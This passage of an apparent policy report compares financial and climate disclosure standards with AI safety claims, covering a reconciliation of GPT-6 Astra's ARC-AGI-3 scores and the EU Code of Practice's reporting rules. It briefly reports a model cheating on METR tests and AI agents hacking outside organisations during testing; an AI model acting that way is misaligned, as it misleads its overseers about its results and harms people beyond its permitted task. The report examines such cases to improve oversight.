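The IASB had to set a baseline for reconciliations at the same time, because international standards did not previously define operating profit. When the board examined 100 companies, it found that more than 60 reported an operating profit, using at least nine different calculations. Reconciliations to that figure would not have been comparable across companies. IFRS 18 therefore defines operating profit and requires every company to report it.

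The two systems can be compatible. The SEC's 2003 rule lets a foreign company include an otherwise prohibited measure in its annual report to the SEC if its own standard-setter requires or expressly permits the measure and the company also uses it in its home-country accounts.

FASB has moved more slowly. In November 2024 it published an invitation to comment on financial key performance indicators, asking whether it should define measures such as EBITDA or require companies to disclose them. Such an invitation is a research step that comes before any exposure draft.

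### Reconciling an AI score

AI developers also publish favourable figures that depend on choices a reader may not notice. The example here is a capability score, which measures how well a model performs but does not directly measure its safety. It suits the method because one organisation ran the same model under two sets of conditions and published both results.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, connects each model to the games through a test harness, which consists of software, tools and settings. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, these features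 preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores in September 2026 as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the higher score. News outlets widely compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. TNW made this mistake in its own launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

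The two Astra scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. Astra scored 62.7% at the "max" setting and 99.9% at "high", one step above the middle. A reconciliation has to separate the two changes:

| Step | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Standard harness, max effort | 62.7% | |
| Switch to the Provider Adapter, still at max effort | 98.6% | +35.9 points |
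| Reduce effort from max to high | 99.9% | +1.3 points |

Under an equal-prominence rule, OpenAI's announcement might then read:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness at max effort, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context-management features at high effort. Nearly all of the difference comes from those features. Only the 62.7% figure is comparable with other models' Standard harness scores.

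The order of the steps makes no difference to the company that adds back $8 million and $7 million, but for Astra it changes how many points are attributed to each step. Changing the harness first adds 35.9 points. If the effort is reduced first, the Standard score falls by 7.9 points to 54.8%, and changing the harness then adds 45.1. The two figures differ because effort matters a great deal with one harness and hardly at all with the other. A rule for AI scores would have to fix the order or require both versions. The table also doesn't show how much each of OpenAI's two features contributed, since ARC Prize tested them together.

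Each step also needs its own test. A company takes its financial adjustments from books it already keeps, but filling in the table required running Astra three times, at a total cost of about $62,000. A frontier developer can afford that, though the cost of a long list of adjustments across dozens of tests would not be trivial.

The baseline isn't necessarily the truer figure. Customers who use Astra with OpenAI's features may care more about the 99.9%. If the games measured a dangerous skill, the higher score would also matter more, since an attacker would use whatever tools worked best. A regulator that copied the prominence rule for such a test should choose a demanding baseline. Otherwise, developers could comply by leading with the result that makes the model look weak.

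### The need for a baseline

ARC Prize could reconcile the scores because it owns the test, defines the Standard harness and runs every model through it. Most AI safety claims have no standard test to reconcile to. When a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, there is no standard set of requests or agreed number of attempts to compare that result against. Even if two developers explained every choice in their private tests, a reader could not convert one result into the other.

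Regulation G does not apply to operating statistics such as unit sales or subscriber numbers, which have no GAAP equivalent that a company could reconcile them to. Most figures in a system card are closer to these statistics than to adjusted profit, which can be reconciled to a GAAP figure.

A regulator could still borrow parts of the regulation before anyone agrees on a baseline. It could ban misleading presentation, require a clear label for each harness and make a developer explain any change since its last system card. If a developer changed its test, it could run the new model on both versions and report both results, much as the SEC's staff expect companies to explain a new adjustment. Readers could then compare one developer's models over time. To compare different developers, they would need a common measure, which a standard-setter would have to write and defend, as FASB did with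 its standard on stock options.

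## The ISSB and sustainability disclosure

Standard-setters sometimes have to write a standard before anyone has a good way to measure what it covers. In 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), the IASB's sister board, told companies to report figures they would mostly have to estimate, such as the greenhouse gases their suppliers emit. AI developers' safety tests are immature too, so anyone writing criteria for safety claims can learn from how the ISSB dealt with weak data.

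### Why ratings of the same company disagreed

Before 2021, several private bodies published competing standards for sustainability reports. Many of these standards were voluntary, and companies had wide discretion over what to report. Investors who wanted to compare companies often relied on ratings from agencies that assessed environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, from emissions to corruption.

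*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 means the scores move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation between credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, is 0.99. MIT Sloan gives the ESG average as 0.61, a figure from an earlier version of the study with five agencies.

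To find out why the agencies disagreed, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and rebuilt each rating from them.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of labour court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
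| Weight | Both include labour practices, but one gives them more importance | 6% |

How much of the disagreement is attributed to measurement and how much to scope depends partly on the method. A different statistical technique made the two about equally important, though weight mattered little under either technique. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope, because the agencies had none in common.

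Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Analysts may specialise in particular companies and let their general opinion of a company influence each of its scores. Some agencies also do not give a good score to any company that leaves the relevant question on their form unanswered, however well it performs.

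Credit ratings are a demanding comparison for ESG ratings, because a default can be observed but nobody can observe whether a company was "sustainable". But more than half of the disagreement between ESG ratings concerned subjects that both agencies covered. If AI evaluators differ for similar reasons, requiring every system card to cover the same list of hazards would solve only part of the problem. METR alone produced three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol when testing a single capability.

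### One board from several

The IFRS Foundation began consulting on a sustainability board in October 2020, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Announces Official Launch of International Sustainability Standards Board*. It announced the ISSB on November 3, 2021, at the COP26 climate conference, and released prototype standards for the new board to work from (IFRS Foundation, 2021). The Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Value Reporting Foundation, which owned the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) standards, agreed to merge into the foundation. The IFRS Foundation completed the two mergers in January and August 2022.

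SASB's work gave the ISSB metrics for 77 industries. The mergers reduced the number of competing bodies but did not produce a single global standard-setter. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards cover companies' effects on society, stayed separate, and the EU wrote its own standards.

The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. S1 covers sustainability risks in general and S2 covers climate. Both serve investors and lenders, as financial accounts do. S2 applies to a climate risk only if it could reasonably be expected to affect the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. Under this test, a company does not have to disclose harm it does to other people unless that harm is likely to affect the company too.

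### How S2 deals with weak measurement

The ISSB's climate standard, *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), begins with governance. A company must name the board or committee responsible for climate risk, state how often that body receives information about it, and report whether executives' pay depends on climate targets. The company must also describe how it identifies and monitors risks. Any company can answer these questions without measuring anything, and an auditor can check most of the answers against minutes and contracts.

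Descriptions of process are hard to compare, however. In the ratings study, the agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, against 0.53 for environmental matters. Their governance scores covered much more than climate oversight, but the low correlation is a reason not to treat a description of committees as a substitute for results. S2 requires companies to disclose metrics as well as describe their processes.

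S2 requires a company to use "all reasonable and supportable information" available "without undue cost or effort" when it looks for climate risks or chooses data for difficult estimates. The company cannot ignore a report it already has, but it need not pay for an expensive study to improve a minor figure. This limit leaves much to the judgment of management, who know better than any outsider what information the company could have obtained.

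S2 also specifies when a company may leave out a number. It can omit the financial effect of a climate risk if it cannot separate that effect from others, or if the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. It can omit a forecast of future effects if it lacks the skills or resources to make one. But it must explain why, describe the effect in words and name the lines in its accounts that the risk may change. It must also give a figure for several risks combined if it can produce a useful one.

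The requirements in S2 grow with a company's abilities. A company with high exposure to climate risk but little expertise may start by describing possible futures in words, but should move to numerical analysis as it learns. A company with both high exposure and expertise must use numerical analysis from the start. A similar rule for AI would let a small developer describe a risk it cannot yet test for, but would require the largest developers to test for it.

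In its first year under S2, a company can leave out emissions from its suppliers and customers, and it may measure its own emissions using a method other than the one S2 normally requires. Every year it must disclose the methods, inputs and assumptions it uses to measure emissions, and why it chose them. It must also "refer to and consider" metrics for its industry, many of them derived from SASB's work, but it can decide that a metric does not apply.

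### Two estimates of the same emissions

Companies divide their emissions into three groups. Scope 1 comes from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and lorries. Scope 2 comes from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 has 15 categories and covers the rest of its value chain, from the production of raw materials to customers' use of its products.

Since a company can rarely put a meter on its suppliers' chimneys, it usually estimates Scope 3 with a simple formula:

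emissions = amount of activity × emission factor

An emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas that a unit of activity typically produces. S2 does not prescribe particular factors, but it directs companies, all else being equal, to prefer direct measurement to estimates and suppliers' own data to industry averages. They should also prefer data that is recent, verified and matches the technology and country concerned. These preferences can conflict, and the company decides how to weigh them.

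In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer buys 10,000 tonnes of steel from a supplier that provides no emissions data. The manufacturer finds two published emission factors.

| Source of the factor | Emissions per tonne of steel | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old national data for the supplier's type of furnace | 1.2 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| This year's global average for all steel | 1.9 tonnes | 19,000 tonnes |

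The national factor matches the technology and the country, while the global average is more recent. A manufacturer could defend either under S2, though the global average gives a total 58% higher. If it used the global average last year and the national factor this year, its reported emissions from steel would fall by 37% without any change in what it bought.

S2 requires the manufacturer to disclose which factors it used, so an alert reader could spot the switch. To undo its effect, the reader would also need to know how much steel the manufacturer bought. A real Scope 3 total may combine hundreds of such calculations, and disclosure helps less as the number grows. Disclosure also helps less when a system card lists dozens of tests, each with its own prompts, tools and scoring rule.

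### Adoption and the 2025 amendments

The UK and 40 partner governments welcomed the ISSB's creation in 2021, according to the UK government's *UK welcomes work to develop global sustainability reporting standards*. That did not commit them to using the ISSB's standards, because each country decides whether to make those standards law, as it does with the IASB's accounting standards.

Countries had already chosen different ways of measuring emissions. S2 normally requires the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used method. The rules of Brazil, India, Mexico, the Philippines and the UK refer to it directly, but Australia, China, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan require some companies to use national schemes. S2 lets those companies keep the local method so they don't have to calculate their emissions twice.

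The ISSB widened this exception in its *Amendments to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Disclosures* (2025), which apply from 2027. A company can now use a local method for just the part of its business that local law covers, and can use the multipliers its government requires for converting other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent. If one country's multiplier for methane is 25 and another's is 28, 1,000 tonnes of methane become 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in one report and 28,000 in the other.

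Another amendment concerns banks, insurers and fund managers, whose Scope 3 emissions include those of the businesses they finance. They may now leave out emissions linked to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. The ISSB did not define a derivative for this purpose, so each company decides what to count as one and explains its choice. The ISSB acknowledged that this would probably make the figures less comparable.

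The ISSB had decided to change its new standards only if companies faced a widespread problem that nothing else would solve, and only if the change would not deprive readers of much useful information or unduly disrupt companies and governments that were adopting the standards. It published draft amendments in April 2025, received 179 responses and issued the final version in December. Eleven of the board's 12 members approved the amendments, and the twelfth was absent.

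The ISSB's changes to S2 took eight months, which is quick compared with FASB's work on stock options, but they were narrow and mostly made reporting easier. The ISSB argued that disclosing methods would limit the loss of comparability. George May made the same argument in 1932 for letting companies choose their accounting methods. The ISSB's position is stronger because S2 has a default method and lists the permitted exceptions, but each new exception brings its position closer to May's.

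### The retreat in the United States and Europe

The SEC adopted its own climate rule, separate from S2, in March 2024. It would have required some public companies to report their emissions and the risks they face from global warming (Newsday, 2026). Opponents sued, and the rule never took effect. The SEC stopped defending it in court in March 2025, after a change of administration (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

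On May 29, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind its climate-related risk disclosure rule. *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (Dewey, 2026) reports that the SEC called the rule "a dramatic overreach of the Commission's statutory authority". The Securities Act of 1933 includes a schedule of items that companies must disclose when they sell securities. The SEC now argues that it can require only disclosures comparable to items like these. It also considers the rule bad policy.

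Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) counts more than 19,000 comments submitted by the August deadline, most of them copies of three form letters. On August 31 the SEC told the court that it was still reviewing the comments.

The SEC's legal argument matters for AI because it depends on how a later commission interprets a general power. If a legislature gave a regulator authority over "safety disclosures" without defining the term, a future head of the agency could decide that the authority never covered test methods. A statute that names test methods and results would be harder to interpret so narrowly, though a legislature could still repeal it.

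California, by contrast, has made climate reporting mandatory, though it too has had delays. Its law, SB 253, requires American companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027. The state's air regulator withdrew its detailed regulation in June 2026 to make changes and had not resubmitted it by the end of August, although it was aiming for first reports on November 10. Its staff have suggested making only five Scope 3 categories compulsory. Similar bills in New York, New Jersey and Illinois have not passed.

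On July 3, 2026, the EU adopted revised sustainability standards for financial years from 2027, as part of the Omnibus, a package meant to reduce the burden of company reporting. A multinational may therefore have to follow Californian law, the EU's standards and a national version of S2 at the same time. Companies also faced competing frameworks before 2021, but they could choose among them, and some are now compulsory.

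### Whether the ISSB standardised too early

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), who measured the disagreement between ratings, do not want regulators to standardise the ratings themselves. They warn that this would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. The same thing could happen with emissions. In the steel example, if the ISSB had required everyone to use the global average, manufacturers would be easier to compare, but one that switched to a cleaner supplier would report no improvement.

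S2 avoids this mistake by leaving the choice of factor open, but this makes disclosures less comparable. A critic could fairly ask what investors gain from a common standard under which two defensible answers differ by 58%. The ISSB also had to amend S2 within two and a half years to deal with problems it had not considered when writing it.

The main argument for starting early is that companies rarely collect data nobody asks them for. In the steel example, both estimates are poor because the supplier provides no figures of its own. If the supplier has to report its Scope 1 emissions, it must start measuring them, and its customers can then improve their Scope 3 estimates by using those figures instead of an average. Published methods also let researchers see which assumptions cause the largest differences, and standard-setters can use that to decide where a stricter rule would help most.

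FASB's footnotes on stock options partly support this argument, because they gave companies years of practice at calculating the cost. But those companies all started from the same concept, fair value, and took many of the inputs from stock markets. Scope 3 data depends on thousands of suppliers, some in countries that require no reports.

Berg and colleagues (2022) saw potential benefits in harmonising what companies disclose. Berg (2025), in *Aggregate Confusion*, a short summary of the research, also supports standard disclosures but fears that regulating how agencies interpret them would hinder innovation. On that view, a standard should specify which facts companies report and leave the overall judgement open. The ISSB's S2 standard mostly does this, since it produces no sustainability score.

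The ISSB was probably right to begin when it did, but there is little evidence yet that companies' estimates are converging. In December 2025 the ISSB observed that many companies were still in the early stages of building their data systems. Its exemptions may also slow progress, because they let less skilled companies leave out more numbers.

A body writing AI criteria could take the same approach by standardising the record of each test, including the model version, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule, before it tries to standardise a score. Better data should bring estimates of carbon emissions closer together, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same quantity whoever estimates it. In AI, however, two evaluators with perfect records of the same test can still disagree about whether an exploit counts as a success.

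### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, has tried to extend these standards to AI. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, offers voluntary guidance to any company that develops or uses AI. It covers how to report AI under S1 and the standards of the EU, SASB and the Global Reporting Initiative, and creates no new standard. None of the existing standards has a topic devoted to AI.

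The draft has the same four parts as S2: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It suggests that a company explain which board members oversee AI, when problems are escalated to them, how contracts divide liability between the company and its customers, and how often its systems are audited. Possible metrics include safety, incident reports and audit results. The draft acknowledges that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of the risks are not suited to numerical measurement. It lets each company decide which metrics would help readers.

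The recommendations could lead a frontier developer to discuss catastrophic risk. Under S1, the developer would report a risk that could damage its own finances. That test captures only part of the danger, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion:

expected yearly cost to society = $5 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $5 billion

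expected yearly cost to shareholders = at most $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million

An investor could reasonably treat the risk as a tenth as serious as it is for everyone else. The draft partly corrects for this by also covering effects on people and society, which the EU's standards and the Global Reporting Initiative's require companies to consider. It suggests ranking those effects by how many people they harm, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to repair, and a catastrophe would rank high on all three.

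But the draft has no criteria for the safety claims themselves. It does not set a threshold for catastrophic risk, require any particular test for dangerous capabilities, or include rules for stating results. A developer could follow every recommendation and still claim that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests without disclosing how many attempts each attacker had.

This gap follows from the draft's purpose. Partnership on AI's launch post, *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, treats system cards as a separate tool for a different audience. The draft lists system cards among the main sources for regulators and safety researchers, and rates companies' SEC filings as of limited use to those researchers.

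## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The Code's safety and security chapter, which explains how developers should test for and report dangerous capabilities, is probably the closest thing in use to an accounting standard for safety claims.

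### What signing the Code does

The Act requires all these providers to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

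These duties do not specify which tests a developer must run or what it must write down. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice, which outside experts draft with help from the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission said in 2024 that it could make the finished code generally valid across the EU through a further legal act, or write common rules itself if the code was inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have since confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

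A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office then focuses on whether the company follows the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, such as a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A gap analysis works somewhat like the SEC's reconciliation of adjusted profits, because even a company that rejects the Code has to explain how its measures compare with the Code's.

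According to CSET, a company that signs the Code is presumed to comply. However, the Code states, in a copy of the European Commission text, that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company can also sign only some chapters, or withdraw its signature at any time.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Its April list had 28 names. Eight of those were missing in September and one name was new, but none of these nine was a major frontier developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the main Chinese developers have not taken part, according to *Executive Summary*, an unsigned online guide to the Code.

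### Three drafts in five months

The AI Office called for participants on July 30, 2024, and opened a consultation that drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. Developers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, civil society groups and academics could apply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session on September 30.

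These participants commented on the Code, but independent experts wrote it. The AI Office appointed the experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts their number at 13. Three of the four groups worked on what became the safety chapter.

The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The experts delivered the final text on July 10, 2025, after missing a May target. The Act's duties for new models began three weeks later, so a much longer delay would have left companies to interpret those duties alone.

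The second draft included key performance indicators meant to help show whether a company had kept its commitments. The third draft dropped them, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Common indicators might have given readers a first set of figures to compare across companies. The experts later condensed the safety commitments from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text.

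It is hard to tell whose objections led to changes like this one, because participants sent their comments through a survey rather than to a public file. In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter mentioned feedback, "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints only in general terms.

### What developers must report

The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires two main documents. The first is a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles the frameworks developers already publish. It must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when the developer's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

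The second document, the Model Report, resembles a system card but goes to the AI Office. In it, the developer must justify its decision that the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also provide all the test results relevant to those risks and explain:

- how it ran each test and which tasks it used;
- how it scored the results;
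- what it did to draw out the model's best performance;
- how the scores compare with human performance, where that applies, and with other versions of the model; and
- how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the model at its most capable.

Every developer must assess four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must use outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found no one qualified.

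The developer must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is very few for detecting the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model cheated in one attempt out of ten, the chance that five random samples would contain no cheating is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The Code partly makes up for this. The developer must add any other samples that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random set. But the first rule works only if the developer notices the cheating, and the second only if the AI Office suspects it.

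The Code also partly settles when a changed model needs a new report. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Even without such a change, it must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months. A new version qualifies for lighter treatment only if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model", apart from minor increases that add no material risk.

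This rule makes it harder for a developer to hide a large change in a series of small ones, because a version that skipped part of the full assessment generally can't become the next reference model. But the developer still judges what is material. It can also use a model released before the Code's publication as a reference without putting it through the full assessment, provided it knows the model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

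A separate chapter calls for technical details from all providers. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies units and rounding. For example, a provider must report to the AI Office the computing power used for training to at least two significant figures, and the energy used in megawatt-hours. Companies that build on the model and national authorities receive less detail on some items. The form does not cover the results of dangerous-capability tests, and providers give it to the AI Office only on request.

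Even these physical quantities may not be fully comparable. Unless the Commission adopts a detailed method for measuring computing power and energy, each provider describes the method it used. Two providers could report the same amount of computation while counting different things. Casper and colleagues found this problem in DeepSeek's reported costs.

### Could a reader compare two Model Reports?

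The Code standardises the contents of a Model Report much more than the results in it.

| Subject | What the Code requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | All developers assess the same four | Which further hazards to include |
| Tiers | Measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| Tests | State-of-the-art methods that others could reproduce | The tasks and the number of attempts |
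| Effort to draw out capabilities | At least as much skill as the relevant attackers have | Which attackers to consider, and how to imitate them |
| Scoring | A description of the method | The method itself |
| Estimate of risk | The probability and severity of harm | Whether to use words, a range or a probability distribution |

Suppose two developers report on the risk of cyberattacks from their models. The first defines its highest tier as a model that can complete half of 100 difficult tasks, and rates the risk as "moderate". The second defines its highest tier as a model that can break into a well-defended company without human help, and estimates a 1–2% yearly chance of more than €1 billion in damage. The Code allows both formats, but a reader could not tell which model is more dangerous. METR's template for such frameworks includes example wording for the tiers, but METR notes that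 developers can customise it and that the Code does not prescribe it.

In accounting terms, the Code regulates disclosure but leaves most of the measurement to the company. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would require OpenAI to explain whether cheating counted as failure in a score, but would not require OpenAI and its competitors to use the same rule.

The AI Office can compare developers in much more detail than the public can. It receives each developer's full Framework and a Model Report redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary without sensitive details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This protects information that could help attackers, but researchers and journalists may not see enough to notice when two developers have tested the same hazard differently.

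### The procedure compared with FASB's

The Commission consulted far more widely than California's legislators needed to, and its procedure shares several steps with accounting's.

| Step | FASB | The EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The board votes on which problems to take up | The AI Act set the subjects and the deadline |
| Independence of the drafters | Seven full-time members who cut ties with their employers | 13 independent experts appointed by the AI Office for one project |
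| Public drafts | Usually one, with at least 60 days for comment on a major change | Three, with 19 days for comment on the third |
| Publication of comments | Letters go on a public file | Participants answered surveys and could see minutes of the developers' workshops |
| Stated reasons | A basis for conclusions explains which alternatives the board rejected | Opening statements, explainers and a list of principles |
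| Votes and dissents | Published with names and reasons | The 2024 plan provided for no vote by the drafters |
| Field testing | Sometimes, as with stock options in 1993 | None in the published timetable |
| Interpretation | The Emerging Issues Task Force, subject to the board's approval | Guidance from the AI Office, and a taskforce of signatories |
| Scheduled review | A review after the standard takes effect | At least every two years |

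Three drafts gave participants more than one chance to respond, which partly makes up for the short deadlines. The lack of a vote matters more than the deadlines, because any expert who thought the final Code too weak left no record like the 1995 dissents on stock options.

The lack of a field test may have mattered less because developers already followed some of the Code's measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares the third draft's safety measures with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But companies' descriptions of their own practices don't show whether two companies would apply the same measure in the same way. A field test could have shown this by having several developers assess the same model and comparing their reports.

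The largest difference is that FASB still exists after it issues a standard, while the Code's 13 experts finished their work in July 2025. The AI Office, which also enforces the Act, then became responsible for guidance and updates. Giving both roles to one office avoids disputes between a standard-setter and a regulator, but nobody outside the Commission has the job of defending the Code's reasoning or correcting its mistakes.

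The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, partly fills the gap by bringing signatories together to help them apply the Code consistently. According to *Executive Summary*, it first met on January 30, 2026, and adopted its rules by consensus.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an outside analysis of Commitment 8, an unclear provision on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The report considers the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the provision's purpose, then gives companies a checklist. The IFRS Interpretations Committee reasoned similarly about cloud software. However, the report offers recommendations rather than a ruling, and it covers how a company is organised rather than how it should measure a hazard.

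The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code every two years, so the first review should take place by about July 2027. Signatories will then decide whether to sign any revised text. A company that dislikes a stricter test could decline to sign the new version and demonstrate compliance another way. FASB's standards would have narrowed accounting choices much less if each company could have declined the amendments.

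### Objections from civil society and industry

The complaint that developers had privileged access concerns workshops that the chairs held only for model providers. The first took place on October 23, 2024, before any draft existed. The European Commission acknowledged that the first draft drew on a workshop of this kind. Civil society groups could speak in the working groups and send written comments, but the published plan included no equivalent meetings for them.

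The Commission justified the workshops by describing providers as the Code's main addressees, and it promised to give all participants minutes. Developers know more than anyone else about what their tests can detect, and FASB also talks to the companies it regulates. But minutes are a weak safeguard when the public cannot read the written comments or a reasoned answer to them. It is hard to tell from the record whether developers weakened the Code.

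ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, makes a different objection in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It argues that best practices in AI safety often treat ethical, legal and social questions as merely technical ones. This criticism has some force because the Code defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as best. The "accepted principles" that American auditors cited in the 1930s had the same weakness. The Code requires more than best practice in several places, including model evaluations, but someone still has to decide what the state of the art is.

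*Executive Summary* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as objecting to the Code's "legal uncertainties" and to measures that go beyond the Act. The Commission replied that companies that did not sign might face more oversight. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites the official position that the Code helps companies meet existing obligations without adding new ones or extra burdens.

Kaplan is right that the Code is far more specific than the four duties in Article 55. For example, the Code suggests that evaluators normally need at least 20 business days for a test. But guidance has to be more specific than the general duty it explains, and Meta remained free to meet the Act's requirements in other ways. The claim that the Code adds no burden is less convincing in practice, because a company that doesn't sign may have to explain its own measures in more detail.

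The chairs of the safety chapter wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find better ways to identify the most advanced models. They also asked for a secure channel for whistleblowers, a team to watch for new developments, and 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

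### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Companies have until August 2, 2027, to make older models comply, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The AI Office also opened the whistleblower channel that the chairs had requested, and employees can use it to report anonymously (Help Net Security, 2026, *How to report an AI Act violation in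 the EU*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

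The AI Office could use that power to compare models before anyone agrees on a common test, by running two developers' models through the same tasks and scoring them in the same way. However, it would be choosing the measurement rules as part of enforcement, without the drafts and comments that preceded the Code.

In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. The requests followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

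Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Code covers development more clearly, because signatories agree to manage risks before a model's release as well as afterwards. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but it is voluntary. If the Act does not cover an incident during testing, the AI Office may be unable to punish a company for breaking its promise to report it.

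## Proposals for an AI standards body, 2024 to 2026

No independent board took over from the experts who wrote the EU Code. Since 2024, researchers, executives and a law professor have proposed permanent bodies that would write standards for AI and revise them as models change. Most of the 2026 proposals are based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, rather than on FASB.

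### Two models from finance

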